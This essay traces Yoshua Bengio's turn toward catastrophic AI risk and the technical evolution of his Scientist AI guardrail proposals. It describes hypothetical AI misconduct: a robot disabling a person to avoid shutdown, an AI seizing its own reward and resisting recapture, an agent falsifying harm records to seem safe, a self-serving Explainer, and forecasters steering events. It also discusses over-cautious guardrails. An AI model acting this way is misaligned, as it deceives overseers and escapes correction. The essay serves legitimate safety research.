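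Bengio had some contact before 2023 with people who took the danger seriously. In the 2017 version of "The Consciousness Prior", he acknowledged funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that counted AI risk among its priorities. The paper is about learning concepts and does not discuss safety, so the funding is evidence only of contact, not of agreement. Bengio's discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities in 2017 and 2018 led to the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, which he has since cited mainly as early work on AI's social harms, such as discrimination and the concentration of power.

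He also read a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an AI with badly specified goals could escape human control. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalled that he understood the argument intellectually but still thought the danger was far in the future.

A Facebook debate that autumn supports this recollection. It began with *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell answered with a toy problem about a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, its best plan includes disabling the person, even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun replied that people clever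 enough to build such a machine would not be stupid enough to leave out safeguards.

Bengio moderated the debate and asked LeCun to respond to Russell. According to the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio thought it unclear whether misaligned goals could be fixed for certain, though he considered a future solution plausible. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. He also liked Russell's suggestion that an AI should estimate whether its actions might hurt people and avoid those that might. Scientist AI's guardrail resembles this idea, but the comment alone does not show that one led to the other. Bengio still believed that such machines were "not for tomorrow".

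### From ChatGPT to the August essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio's public position then changed over several months:

- **March 2023:** He signs an open letter calling for a pause in the development of models more powerful than GPT-4. At least 1,000 technology leaders and AI experts supported it, according to Mannie (2023) at Global News.
- **22 May:** He publishes *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, shortly after his first proposal for a safe "AI scientist".
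- **30 May:** He and Hinton are the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter Obsolete notes that the heads of the top AI companies signed too.
- **22 June:** He debates LeCun and others in Toronto.
- **24 June:** He publishes *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue with an imagined sceptic.
- **July:** He testifies before the US Senate about AI threats to democracy, society and national security.
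- **12 August:** He publishes the essay on the psychology of his change of mind.

In the August essay, Bengio wrote that he first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found some and took them as signs that it was still far from system-2 reasoning. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. That improvement was awkward for Bengio, whose own papers had argued that deep learning lacked important ingredients.

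Bengio's own research made the remaining gap look smaller. He wrote that he had been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing system-2 abilities. He did not name the method, but the dates fit GFlowNets. In the June FAQ, he wrote that one likely route to superhuman AI was to take existing generative models and train them as inference machines with system-2 objectives. He linked to a blog post on this, and his description closely matches the plan he had published with Hu earlier that year. The research behind Scientist AI therefore contributed to his alarm before he presented it as part of a solution.

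He gave other reasons. Anyone could cheaply adapt a harmless model for malicious use, and a program called Auto-GPT had already turned ChatGPT into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. When he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

### The argument about rogue AI

Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His argument that people could build one has five steps:

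1. Human-level machine intelligence is possible, because the brain is a biological machine. To deny this, one would have to believe that intelligence needs something supernatural or depends on the material that does the computing.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet, whereas a person can convey only about 39 bits a second by speaking.
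3. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals. Developers already train goal-seeking systems with reinforcement learning, and a system with a goal has to form subgoals to reach it.
4. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity. If someone asked it to fix climate change, for instance, it might design a virus to reduce the human population.
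5. Nobody knows how to provide that guarantee. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they discovered how to build superintelligence.

Bengio acknowledged that each step shows only what could happen, not what will. To argue that the danger is also likely, he described several ways it might come about. The simplest is that someone who wants to kill many people builds a rogue AI on purpose. Anyone can copy software, whereas nuclear weapons require scarce materials and a lot of money. An AI could also become dangerous by accident, if it adopts a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal. Competition adds to the risk, because companies and armies may gain an advantage by giving their systems more autonomy.

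An AI might also learn to control its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. In a podcast with Rashmi Mohan (2024), Bengio compared such an AI to a caged grizzly bear trained with fish. The bear behaves well because it wants the fish. If it breaks out, it can take the fish directly, and then has a reason to stop anyone from putting it back in the cage.

The five steps leave out defence. Even if someone built a rogue AI, other people might have equally capable systems to stop it. Bengio dealt with this in the FAQ by asking readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

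- **A:** within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** given A, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** given A, someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

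The square brackets give the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If a reader chooses 50% for A, 20% for B, 50% for C and 90% for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. Lowering D, the confidence in the defences, to 50% raises the risk to 15%. Bengio did not fill in the numbers himself.

As a first step, Bengio recommended banning autonomy and agency in systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also wanted international treaties, and argued that reducing poverty and improving mental health care would leave fewer people wanting to cause mass harm. He rejected a world government that watches everyone, because he expected it to devote itself to staying in power.

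### The Munk Debate

On 22 June Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against this. Von Wendt (2023) summarised the four positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and admitted a heavy bias towards Bengio's side.

Bengio's two opponents, Mitchell and LeCun, disagreed with him for different reasons. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, so she would have put A close to zero in Bengio's poll. She called the threat ungrounded speculation and thought a truly superintelligent system would understand what people really wanted. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but thought people would build it safely, and that well-intentioned people would have better AI than malicious ones. This implies a low value for C and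 a high one for D. He considered extinction by AI about as likely as extinction by an asteroid.

Bengio's written replies appeared in the FAQ two days later. He argued that an AI could understand people's wishes without acting on them, just as a corporation can understand the purpose of a law and still exploit its loopholes. He also doubted that people would always refuse to build something unsafe. In 1945 physicists tested the first atomic bomb despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. He agreed that defensive AI could help, but said people would first need to know how to make it safe. He worried most about a sudden algorithmic advance that put one system far ahead of all the others.

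This last reply answers LeCun's argument about defence only if such a jump is likely. His argument is much stronger if progress is gradual and many groups have similar systems. Bengio himself wrote that slower progress would give society a chance to adapt.

The FAQ's imagined sceptic also uses the image of hidden mountains that Bengio had borrowed from LeCun in 2018. Bengio answered "Very true", but said his concern did not depend on scaling being enough. He argued that researchers with billions of dollars in funding were working on all the known obstacles and might overcome them within a few years.

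The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The voting system failed at the end, so people voted later by email, and the three-point drop could easily reflect who replied.

### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Mitchell also argued that focusing on extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Bengio had made much the same complaint to Ford in 2018. In the FAQ he called it "a very important point" but denied that people had to choose. He wrote that nobody would ignore future sea-level rise just because climate change was already causing droughts. Audits, safety tests and government oversight could address both kinds of harm. He also described discrimination by AI as a form of misalignment, because developers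 do not intend it.

Bengio's boldest reply was that media interest in extinction risk was helping the campaign against current harms more than any earlier effort had. He cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak as evidence. The declarations showed that politicians were interested, but not that they would address discrimination or surveillance.

The complaint came up again in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, which quotes a writer, Reisner, who heard Bengio warn at a NeurIPS conference that people might one day use powerful AI to sway public opinion. Reisner objected that Bengio had not mentioned the fake videos already doing so, or the mental-health problems linked to chatbots. This is fair criticism of the talk, but Bengio had discussed manipulation and discrimination for years.

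### How he has told the story since

Bengio emphasised his family more in later accounts, though he had already written about his grandchild in August 2023. In a 2025 talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments but not taken them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He credited "love, not fear" for the change. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he wanted his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and that even a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable.

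In his October 2026 letter to AI researchers, Bengio accused himself of "motivated reasoning", of believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He had put this more mildly in the 2023 essay, where he remembered "somehow looking the other way". He also recalled in the letter that he had assumed others would fix any remote danger in time, which fits his comment to Ford in the 2018 interview that it was fine that some people studied the question.

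Other details are simpler in the letter than in his earlier accounts. He writes that he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks at the moment ChatGPT came out, but in 2023 he had described a concern that grew through the winter and spring. TIME reported the same gradual change after an interview that August. The earlier version is more reliable because he gave it within months of the events. He also writes in the letter that he was unable to face the possibility that his work could do harm. That may be true of catastrophic harm, but he had been warning about weapons and manipulation since at least 2016.

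The August essay may understate how much Bengio had considered these risks before. He wrote that it had never crossed his mind that some code should not be in everyone's hands, yet in 2019 he had asked how to stop one reckless person from unleashing dangerous AI. He may not have applied that worry to publishing research.

It is also hard to say how far his forecasts moved. In June 2023 he said his estimate for superhuman AI had fallen from 20–100 years to 5–20. In August he described his earlier estimate for human-level AI as "decades to centuries", and in a radio interview with David Remnick he said most AI researchers had expected it in about 50 years. He had refused to give Ford any figure in 2018, so the earlier estimates are all reconstructions.

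Whether motivated reasoning is the right explanation depends on how sincerely Bengio believed his long forecasts. He told Mohan that he had expected AI to need at least ten years, perhaps several decades, to master language. ChatGPT refuted that belief, and his views changed within months, as they should have if the belief was sincere. But by 2019 he had already accepted that misalignment was unsolved and that one reckless person might be enough, and he kept trying to close the gap with human intelligence. Either motivated reasoning or a sincere belief that there was plenty of time would explain that.

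## How did the first safety proposals turn Bayesian inference into a bound on harm?

Bengio first presented Bayesian inference as a route to safety in May 2023, in *AI Scientists*. Earlier that year, he and Hu had proposed a similar design to make AI more reliable. *AI Scientists* argued that such a system could provide many of the benefits of advanced AI without anyone building an agent. The system would only form theories and answer questions by averaging over them, and its training would not refer to any goals.

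### Leaving decisions to people

Bengio wanted to leave out goals because an AI with a goal may adopt subgoals nobody foresaw. Even the pursuit of knowledge would not be an explicit goal of his proposed system. People would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The AI could suggest experiments, but people would choose whether to run them. Bengio recommended banning powerful autonomous systems, which he called "executives", unless someone proved them safe.

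The essay cites the work by Deleu and colleagues on causal graphs, along with three other papers, as evidence that large neural networks can approximate Bayesian inference. One of the other three, from Bengio's group, used GFlowNets to train models with latent variables. Another, by Ke and colleagues, covered inferring causal structure, and the third described TabPFN, a transformer that classifies small tables of data in a second.

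The essay also mentions Russell's suggestion that an AI should estimate its uncertainty about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them. Bengio had liked a similar idea in the 2019 Facebook debate. In 2023 he presented his own proposal as a way to avoid the problem altogether, but his 2024 work came much closer to Russell's approach.

### What early critics objected to

Critics responded online within days. They noted that the system resembled older proposals for "tool" and "oracle" AI, and argued that it could still do great harm if people with bad intentions or poor judgement used it. In a detailed reply, one critic wrote that human ethics already lagged behind technology. Bengio's system would speed up technology, the critic argued, while his essay offered little to improve ethics except better education, which works slowly. The critic thought AI would have to help work out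 ethics too, but that if an AI surpassed people in both science and ethics, there would be less reason to stop it from acting.

Others pointed out that a program like Auto-GPT could easily turn the system into an agent, and that a rogue AI could use it as an adviser. One reader asked whether the system was safe because it couldn't act or because it had no motive to cause harm. The difference matters if, for example, people only briefly review large programs the system has written before running them.

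Bengio's later writing dealt mainly with the objection about agents. In the original essay, he had called it safe to use the system for answering questions. A revised version, online by May 2025, splits the design into two networks. The "AI Scientist" generates theories, and a second network learns from it to answer questions. Bengio calls the second network an "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and act on the answers. He also proposes using the AI Scientist to estimate whether another system's actions would cause harm. In his 2025 FAR.AI talk, he recommended regulation as well as this kind of guardrail.

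The objection about misuse remains largely unanswered. Bengio acknowledged from the start that safe designs would not stop others from building unsafe ones, and he treated this as a political problem.

### Looking for the worst plausible theory

Bengio proposed an automatic check on harm in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He asked whether unlimited computing power would make it possible to design a provably safe AI, and imagined one that kept track of every plausible theory, meaning every theory with a high posterior probability. The AI could then reject any action that at least one of these theories predicted would cause major harm. The correct theory should be among the plausible ones, so if it predicts such harm, the AI will reject the action.

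To apply the rule, the AI would search for a theory H that satisfies this condition:

P(H, harm | action, context, data) > threshold

The left side is the posterior probability of the theory multiplied by the probability of harm if the theory is true. Bengio compared the search to a person hesitating when a plausible disaster comes to mind. A neural network could learn to propose such theories, or it might prove mathematically that none exists. Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore the proof-based approach.

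A fixed threshold can fail when the posterior is spread over many theories. Suppose 100 theories each have a posterior of 1%, 90 of them predict harm with certainty, and the threshold is 2%. No single theory exceeds the threshold, so the search finds nothing, even though the average risk is 90%.

Bengio suggested describing harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He did not want people to label examples of harm instead, because a network could fit the examples without learning the concept. The AI would consider every plausible interpretation of the description. This partly answers the critic who wanted AI to help with ethics, since the AI would interpret a standard that people still set.

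The essay distinguishes three kinds of error in an approximate posterior:

- **Inaccurate probabilities:** the network has the right theories but slightly wrong figures. More training can reduce these errors, and measuring them gives a margin of safety.
- **Spurious theories:** the network includes theories that do not fit the data. These can make the AI too cautious, but the correct theory is still there to warn of harm.
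- **Missing theories:** the network overlooks a theory that deserves a high probability. Bengio considered this the most serious danger, because the AI could then be confidently wrong about harm.

As in the alarm example, sampling from the network cannot reveal a theory the network has missed. Bengio proposed exploring theories more widely during training and making sure that the AI considered every theory in the scientific literature. If this worked, the AI would miss only theories that people had missed too.

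### From an essay to a theorem

In August 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argued that safety tests can reveal bad behaviour, but passing them does not show that an AI is safe, because it may behave differently in new situations or recognise that it is being tested. A guardrail would instead check each action just before the AI takes it.

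The paper illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the correct member. Using the highest estimate avoids this, since it is never lower than the correct one. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues also take posterior probabilities into account.

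Suppose an AI agent proposes giving a patient a new drug, and three theories could explain how the drug works:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of serious harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe for almost everyone | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B: occasionally damages the liver | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C: blocks an enzyme this patient needs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, 5.36%. Theory C has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is the probability of harm under C, which is 50%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the drug based on the average but block it based on the cautious estimate. The average understates the risk by a factor of nine if C is true, while the cautious estimate overstates it by a factor of 500 if A is true.

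The theorems assume that the possible theories form a list, which may be infinite, and that the true theory is on it with a prior probability above zero. They also assume that harm is a yes-or-no event to which each theory assigns a probability, and that the guardrail has access to the exact posterior.

### When the observations are independent

In the simplest case, each observation is an independent draw from the same source, and no two theories make identical predictions. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

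Suppose the true theory is that 80% of pneumonia patients have crackles, and a rival theory puts the figure at 50%. Each new patient changes the odds between the theories. On a logarithmic scale, the average change in favour of the true theory is the KL divergence between them:

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

After 50 patients, the odds have typically shifted by a factor of about 15,000. A rival hypothesis whose predictions are closer to the truth takes longer to rule out.

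The bound on harm follows in two lines. Write P(τ) for the posterior of a theory τ and h(τ) for the probability of harm if τ is true. Let τ* be the true theory and τ′ the cautious one, which has the largest product. By definition:

P(τ′) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ*) × h(τ*)

Once the true theory τ* has the highest posterior, P(τ′) is at most P(τ*). The inequality then holds only if h(τ′) is at least h(τ*), so the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

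The theorem guarantees that this moment will arrive, but not by when. In the drug example, the cautious estimate of 50% is safe whichever theory is true, because it is the highest figure in the table. But if misleading early results cut the posterior of C to 0.005, C's product falls to 0.0025. B then has the largest product, and the cautious estimate drops to B's figure of 1%. If C is true, that estimate is 50 times too low.

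### When the observations depend on one another

An agent's observations are usually not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never reach a posterior of 1, but its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. For any small number δ, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below this level:

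δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.005.

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, 1 / P(τ*), which never rises on average when the true theory generates the data. If the two theories in the crackles example start out equally probable, the inverse is 2. A patient with crackles lowers it to 1.625, and one without raises it to 3.5. The true theory gives these outcomes probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the average is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, the same as before.

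For the posterior to fall from 0.1 to 0.005, its inverse would have to rise twentyfold, from 10 to 200. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse to the price of a share that does not rise on average. The chance of a twentyfold increase is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price.

The largest product divided by the minimum posterior is therefore a simple bound on harm, but it is often useless. In the drug example, if the true theory had a prior of 0.1, the bound would be 0.05 / 0.005 = 10, which rules nothing out because no probability can be higher than 1.

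A better bound uses the highest probability of harm among a set of plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, these fractions are 0.6/0.6 = 100% for A, 0.3/0.9 = 33% for B and 0.1/1 = 10% for C. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set always contains the true theory. As long as it does, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk. With δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.1, α must be below 0.005, so C stays in the set and the bound is 50%. Raising α to 0.2 would exclude C and lower the bound to 1%, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

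Unlike the theorem for independent data, this one applies from the first observation. Bengio and colleagues describe its key step as essentially identical to a theorem from a 2022 paper on imitation learning by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. The mathematics behind the stronger bound therefore came from earlier research by Cohen, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and not from Bengio's group. The 2024 paper cites work by Deleu, Hu and others in Bengio's group as evidence that neural networks may be able to estimate the posterior.

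### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add a point to the arm's average reward. The agent knows the features but not the list, so it starts with 2^10 = 1,024 equally probable theories about which features are on it. Each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The agent updates its posterior after every pull and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

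The machine explodes and kills the agent if a reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm. Pulling the best arm therefore causes an explosion half the time. The rate falls to 16% for an arm whose average reward is one point lower, and to 2.3% for an arm two points lower. The agent tends to choose the most dangerous arms, and each guardrail has to block those whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

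The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. They compared guardrails based on the two theorems with one that used the average risk and one that was given the true theory. With a strict enough limit, the guardrails using the true theory and the average risk both prevented every death, so the test is weak evidence that an agent needs the theorems' more cautious bounds. The test also violated the first theorem's assumptions, because the observations were not independent and some theories made identical predictions.

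With a limit of 10% per pull, even the cheating guardrail allowed a moderately high rate of deaths. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each would give a 93% chance of death. The actual rate must have been lower, because average rewards in this game are whole numbers, so the riskiest arm that passes a correct 10% limit explodes only 2.3% of the time. Even so, 25 pulls of that arm give a 44% chance of death. To keep the total risk below 1% over 25 actions, the limit would have to be about 0.04% per action, and an AI that takes millions of actions would need a far lower one.

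### Where the bound fails

The guarantee can fail if the true theory is not on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an AI that considers only two theories, for instance that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. When there have been five more heads than tails, the odds are 69 to 1 in favour of the first theory, and the same lead for tails reverses them. As the tosses continue, the AI keeps swinging from near-certainty in one wrong theory to near-certainty in the other. The posterior tends to favour the theories that best predict the data as a whole, but these may still be wrong about harm. In his February essay, Bengio hoped to avoid this by allowing any computer program to serve as a theory, which makes the list long enough to include any explanation a person could conceive.

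A poor approximation to the posterior can be just as dangerous. If a neural network overlooks theory C in the drug example, the average risk falls from 5% to 0.4%, and the cautious estimate falls from 50% to 1%. Taking the worst case does not protect against a theory missing from the calculation. An agent might also learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. In the seminar abstract *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio raised the related possibility that training itself could create loopholes that make harm estimates too optimistic.

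Bengio stressed that approximating the posterior more closely requires more computation but not more data, so greater computing power could make the guardrail safer. But the extra computation helps only if training finds the missing theories, and the set of plausible theories in the stronger bound is much harder to approximate than the posterior. *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, a forum post by one of the paper's co-authors, also describes obtaining the Bayesian oracle as the hard part. The post compares the aim to "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

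Data about harm can also mislead. Accurate records cannot distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when someone records it, because the two theories agree until a record is false. An agent that learns to falsify the records could then appear safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting any tampering with the records as a harm, so that the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance.

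Even with a perfect posterior, the bound may be too cautious to be useful. The stronger theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. If priors depend on length, as Bengio proposed, and the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 10^-30. With δ at 0.05, α would have to be below 4 × 10^-32, so a theory with almost no support could block an action. In his February essay, Bengio suggests reducing the problem by letting the AI refer to known theories instead of writing them out. Picking one theory from a catalogue of a million takes only 20 bits, which raises its prior to about one in a million. This would not help if nobody had published the true theory.

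More data can eliminate many unlikely theories. The rival theory about crackles would drop out of the set after about 400 patients, even with α at 4 × 10^-32. But data cannot eliminate a theory that agrees with the truth about everything so far and predicts disaster only from the next action. Such theories can always be constructed, and only their low prior can keep them out of the set.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could show the agent which behaviour is safe. In the slot-machine test, an episode ended when the guardrail rejected every arm. A doctor cannot always stop safely, because a patient may die without treatment.

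## What did the 2025 and 2026 designs keep, drop and add?

The 2024 bound on harm assumed that a guardrail had access to the posterior over theories. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a system that would approximate that posterior. Its world model would generate causal theories, and its inference machine would use them to answer questions. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a design that still aims for the posterior but has no separate world model. A Predictor evaluates individual statements, and an Explainer proposes which statements to consider. LawZero, which Bengio launched between the two papers, continued the work.

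### The February 2025 design

The world model has to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability. A theory consists of statements, in ordinary or formal language, with arrows from causes to effects. Bengio and colleagues cite the first GFlowNet paper for the training method, and Deleu and colleagues' work as evidence that a neural network can sample causal models this way. They expect good theories to break down into many small mechanisms, citing Schölkopf and colleagues' programme, Goyal and Bengio's paper on inductive biases, and the 2019 experiments on adaptation speed.

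The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. It can answer at once or generate an explanation first. The 2025 paper cites Goyal and Bengio's account of fast and slow thinking for these two modes, and Hu and colleagues' work on chains of thought for the explanations.

The world model would generate much of the inference machine's training data, as Bengio and Hu had proposed in 2023, because it can produce situations whose causes are already known. In 1995 Hinton's group trained the recognition network of the Helmholtz machine on "fantasies" in much the same way. The two methods have a similar weakness, since a world model with poor theories will produce unrealistic examples.

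The system assigns probabilities to events, not sentences. A language model has to divide its probability among "the patient has pneumonia", "it's pneumonia" and every other wording, so no single sentence gets the full 47% from the doctor's example. Working with statements that are true or false avoids this and lets the system multiply probabilities along an argument. If the first step has a probability of 90%, and the second has a probability of 80% when the first is true, the probability that both are true is 72%.

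Limited computing power would affect which theories the system favours. Quantum physics applies to large molecules, but working out its predictions for them takes too much computation. A weak inference machine would underestimate how well quantum physics fits the data and favour a cruder theory from chemistry. Bengio and colleagues see this as a reason why science needs theories at several levels, but it also means that the system's confidence in a theory depends partly on how easy the theory is to use. The Helmholtz machine had the same bias, because its generative network came to favour explanations that the recognition network could infer.

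The larger problem, as in Bengio's 2024 essay, is that the world model may never find some theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain can suggest where to look, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all.

In 2025, the researchers also planned to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail in the short term. In the long term, they wanted to train a system from scratch so that it would not start out imitating people. The 2026 design keeps only the long-term approach. Its Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, although the researchers say experiments with one could still provide useful evidence.

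### From theories to statements

The 2026 design treats every valid statement as a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Bengio and colleagues write Q(y | x) for the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of a statement y in a context x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so contextualization turns it into a statement that somebody said "Hello!".

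The mathematics still includes causal models. Each one is a true-or-false variable that is true if all its equations hold. But no component has to write out a complete model. The Predictor's causal knowledge is implicit in its network, and the Explainer extracts the parts relevant to a question. Fornasiere and colleagues still hope to add a full causal world model eventually.

The Explainer proposes statements without deciding whether they are true. If it proposes a statement z, the Predictor can work out the probability of y in two steps:

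Q(y) = Q(z) × Q(y | z) + Q(not z) × Q(y | not z)

If the Predictor's probabilities are fully consistent with one another, the result is the same whichever z the Explainer picks, so leaving out a statement does no harm. In the 2025 design, by contrast, leaving a theory out of the world model changes the answer.

That is why Fornasiere and colleagues can allow the Explainer, which they call the generator, to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments. They compare it to an untrusted prover in computer science, whose claims a weaker but reliable verifier can check. However, this protection depends on the Predictor's consistency. If the Predictor is overconfident about certain statements, an Explainer that keeps choosing them can push the average in either direction.

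### A flat-Earth claim in the pipeline

Bengio and colleagues take an example from the FAQ of the Flat Earth Society, which claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². On this theory, a dropped apple seems to fall because the ground rises to meet it. The system would process the claim as follows, using probabilities invented for illustration.

Contextualization stores the sentence as a communication act, a record that "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" that the Earth is accelerating upward. This record is true whether or not the claim is. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, written in the form the system reserves for facts and hypotheses about the world.

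During training, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the record. It might add "the FAQ's authors believe the Earth is flat". If they had a 90% chance of publishing the sentence whether or not it was true, the record would be equally likely either way, so neither it nor a thousand copies of it would change the probability of the claim. If the source were usually reliable, the record would count for more, which is one reason to store the source and date.

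Dropping an apple cannot settle the question either, because it would fall the same way on both theories. Measuring gravity in different places can settle it, because gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, whereas a flat disc accelerating upward would give the same reading everywhere. If the readings are a thousand times as probable on a round, rotating Earth as on a flat disc, they reduce the probability of the flat-disc theory from 50% to about 0.1%.

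Suppose a user asks for the probability that the Earth is accelerating upward, and the Predictor's quick answer is 5%. The Explainer then proposes the statement "gravity is stronger at the poles". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 99%, and gives the flat-Earth claim 0.1% if the statement is true and 30% if it is false. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.4%. The gap between 5% and 0.4% is an inconsistency of the kind that training is meant to remove. If the user had asked whether the FAQ contained the claim, the answer would have been close to 100%.

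Before releasing the answer, the guardrail compares the risk of harm from releasing it with the risk from giving no answer. Here the two risks are effectively the same, so the user sees 0.4%. In a more dangerous example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

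Contextualization is the least developed stage. The 2026 paper lists what this stage must achieve but gives no complete algorithm. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements enter the data as facts, and almost everything else enters as a claim. Bengio and colleagues write that scientific theories belong among the claims, so that the system can question the current consensus. Yet one of their examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion from many observations. Somebody has to decide what counts as a fact, and the decision matters because the posterior treats every recorded fact as certain. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors may occur and recommend checks on the data.

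### Training without feedback from the world

A forecaster with some influence over events can be accurate by making its forecasts come true. LawZero imagines a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. Consequence invariance is meant to ensure that training never rewards this. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release. Developers can add the outcomes to a later dataset, but only as ordinary records for training a new Predictor.

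The written rule covers only signals within the training process. A company that abandoned a whole design because customers disliked its answers would also be selecting for consequences, but the rule would not clearly forbid this.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition based on symmetry and illustrate it with a marker on a number line. The marker moves one step left or right each turn. If the system's published forecast is between 25% and 75%, the marker's chance of moving right equals that forecast, so every forecast in this range is correct once published.

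A system could use this freedom to steer. Suppose it forecasts a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker is below 5, and 25% whenever it is above 5. The marker will stay near 5, and the forecasts will always be accurate. But nothing in the setup favours right over left, so consequence invariance requires the forecasts to be symmetric around 0. If the system forecasts 75% at −3, it must forecast 25% at 3. The steering system forecasts 75% at both positions, so it violates consequence invariance.

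A system that pulls the marker towards 0 satisfies the definition because its forecasts are mirror images, so the definition cannot rule out steering towards a symmetrical target. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which they do not analyse. They also say that consequence invariance is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour, and that the exact relationship between the mathematical definition and the informal rule is still open.

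Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment at the point of use. In 2025 the proposed solution was to ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. The 2026 design instead treats each published answer as an intervention and looks for a forecast q that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

On the number line, every forecast from 25% to 75% satisfies this condition. The Scaffold, which is the researchers' name for the ordinary software around the Predictor, has to choose one using written rules that people can inspect. It might choose the forecast with the lowest estimated risk of harm. Any preference about outcomes is then part of the Scaffold, not the Predictor's network.

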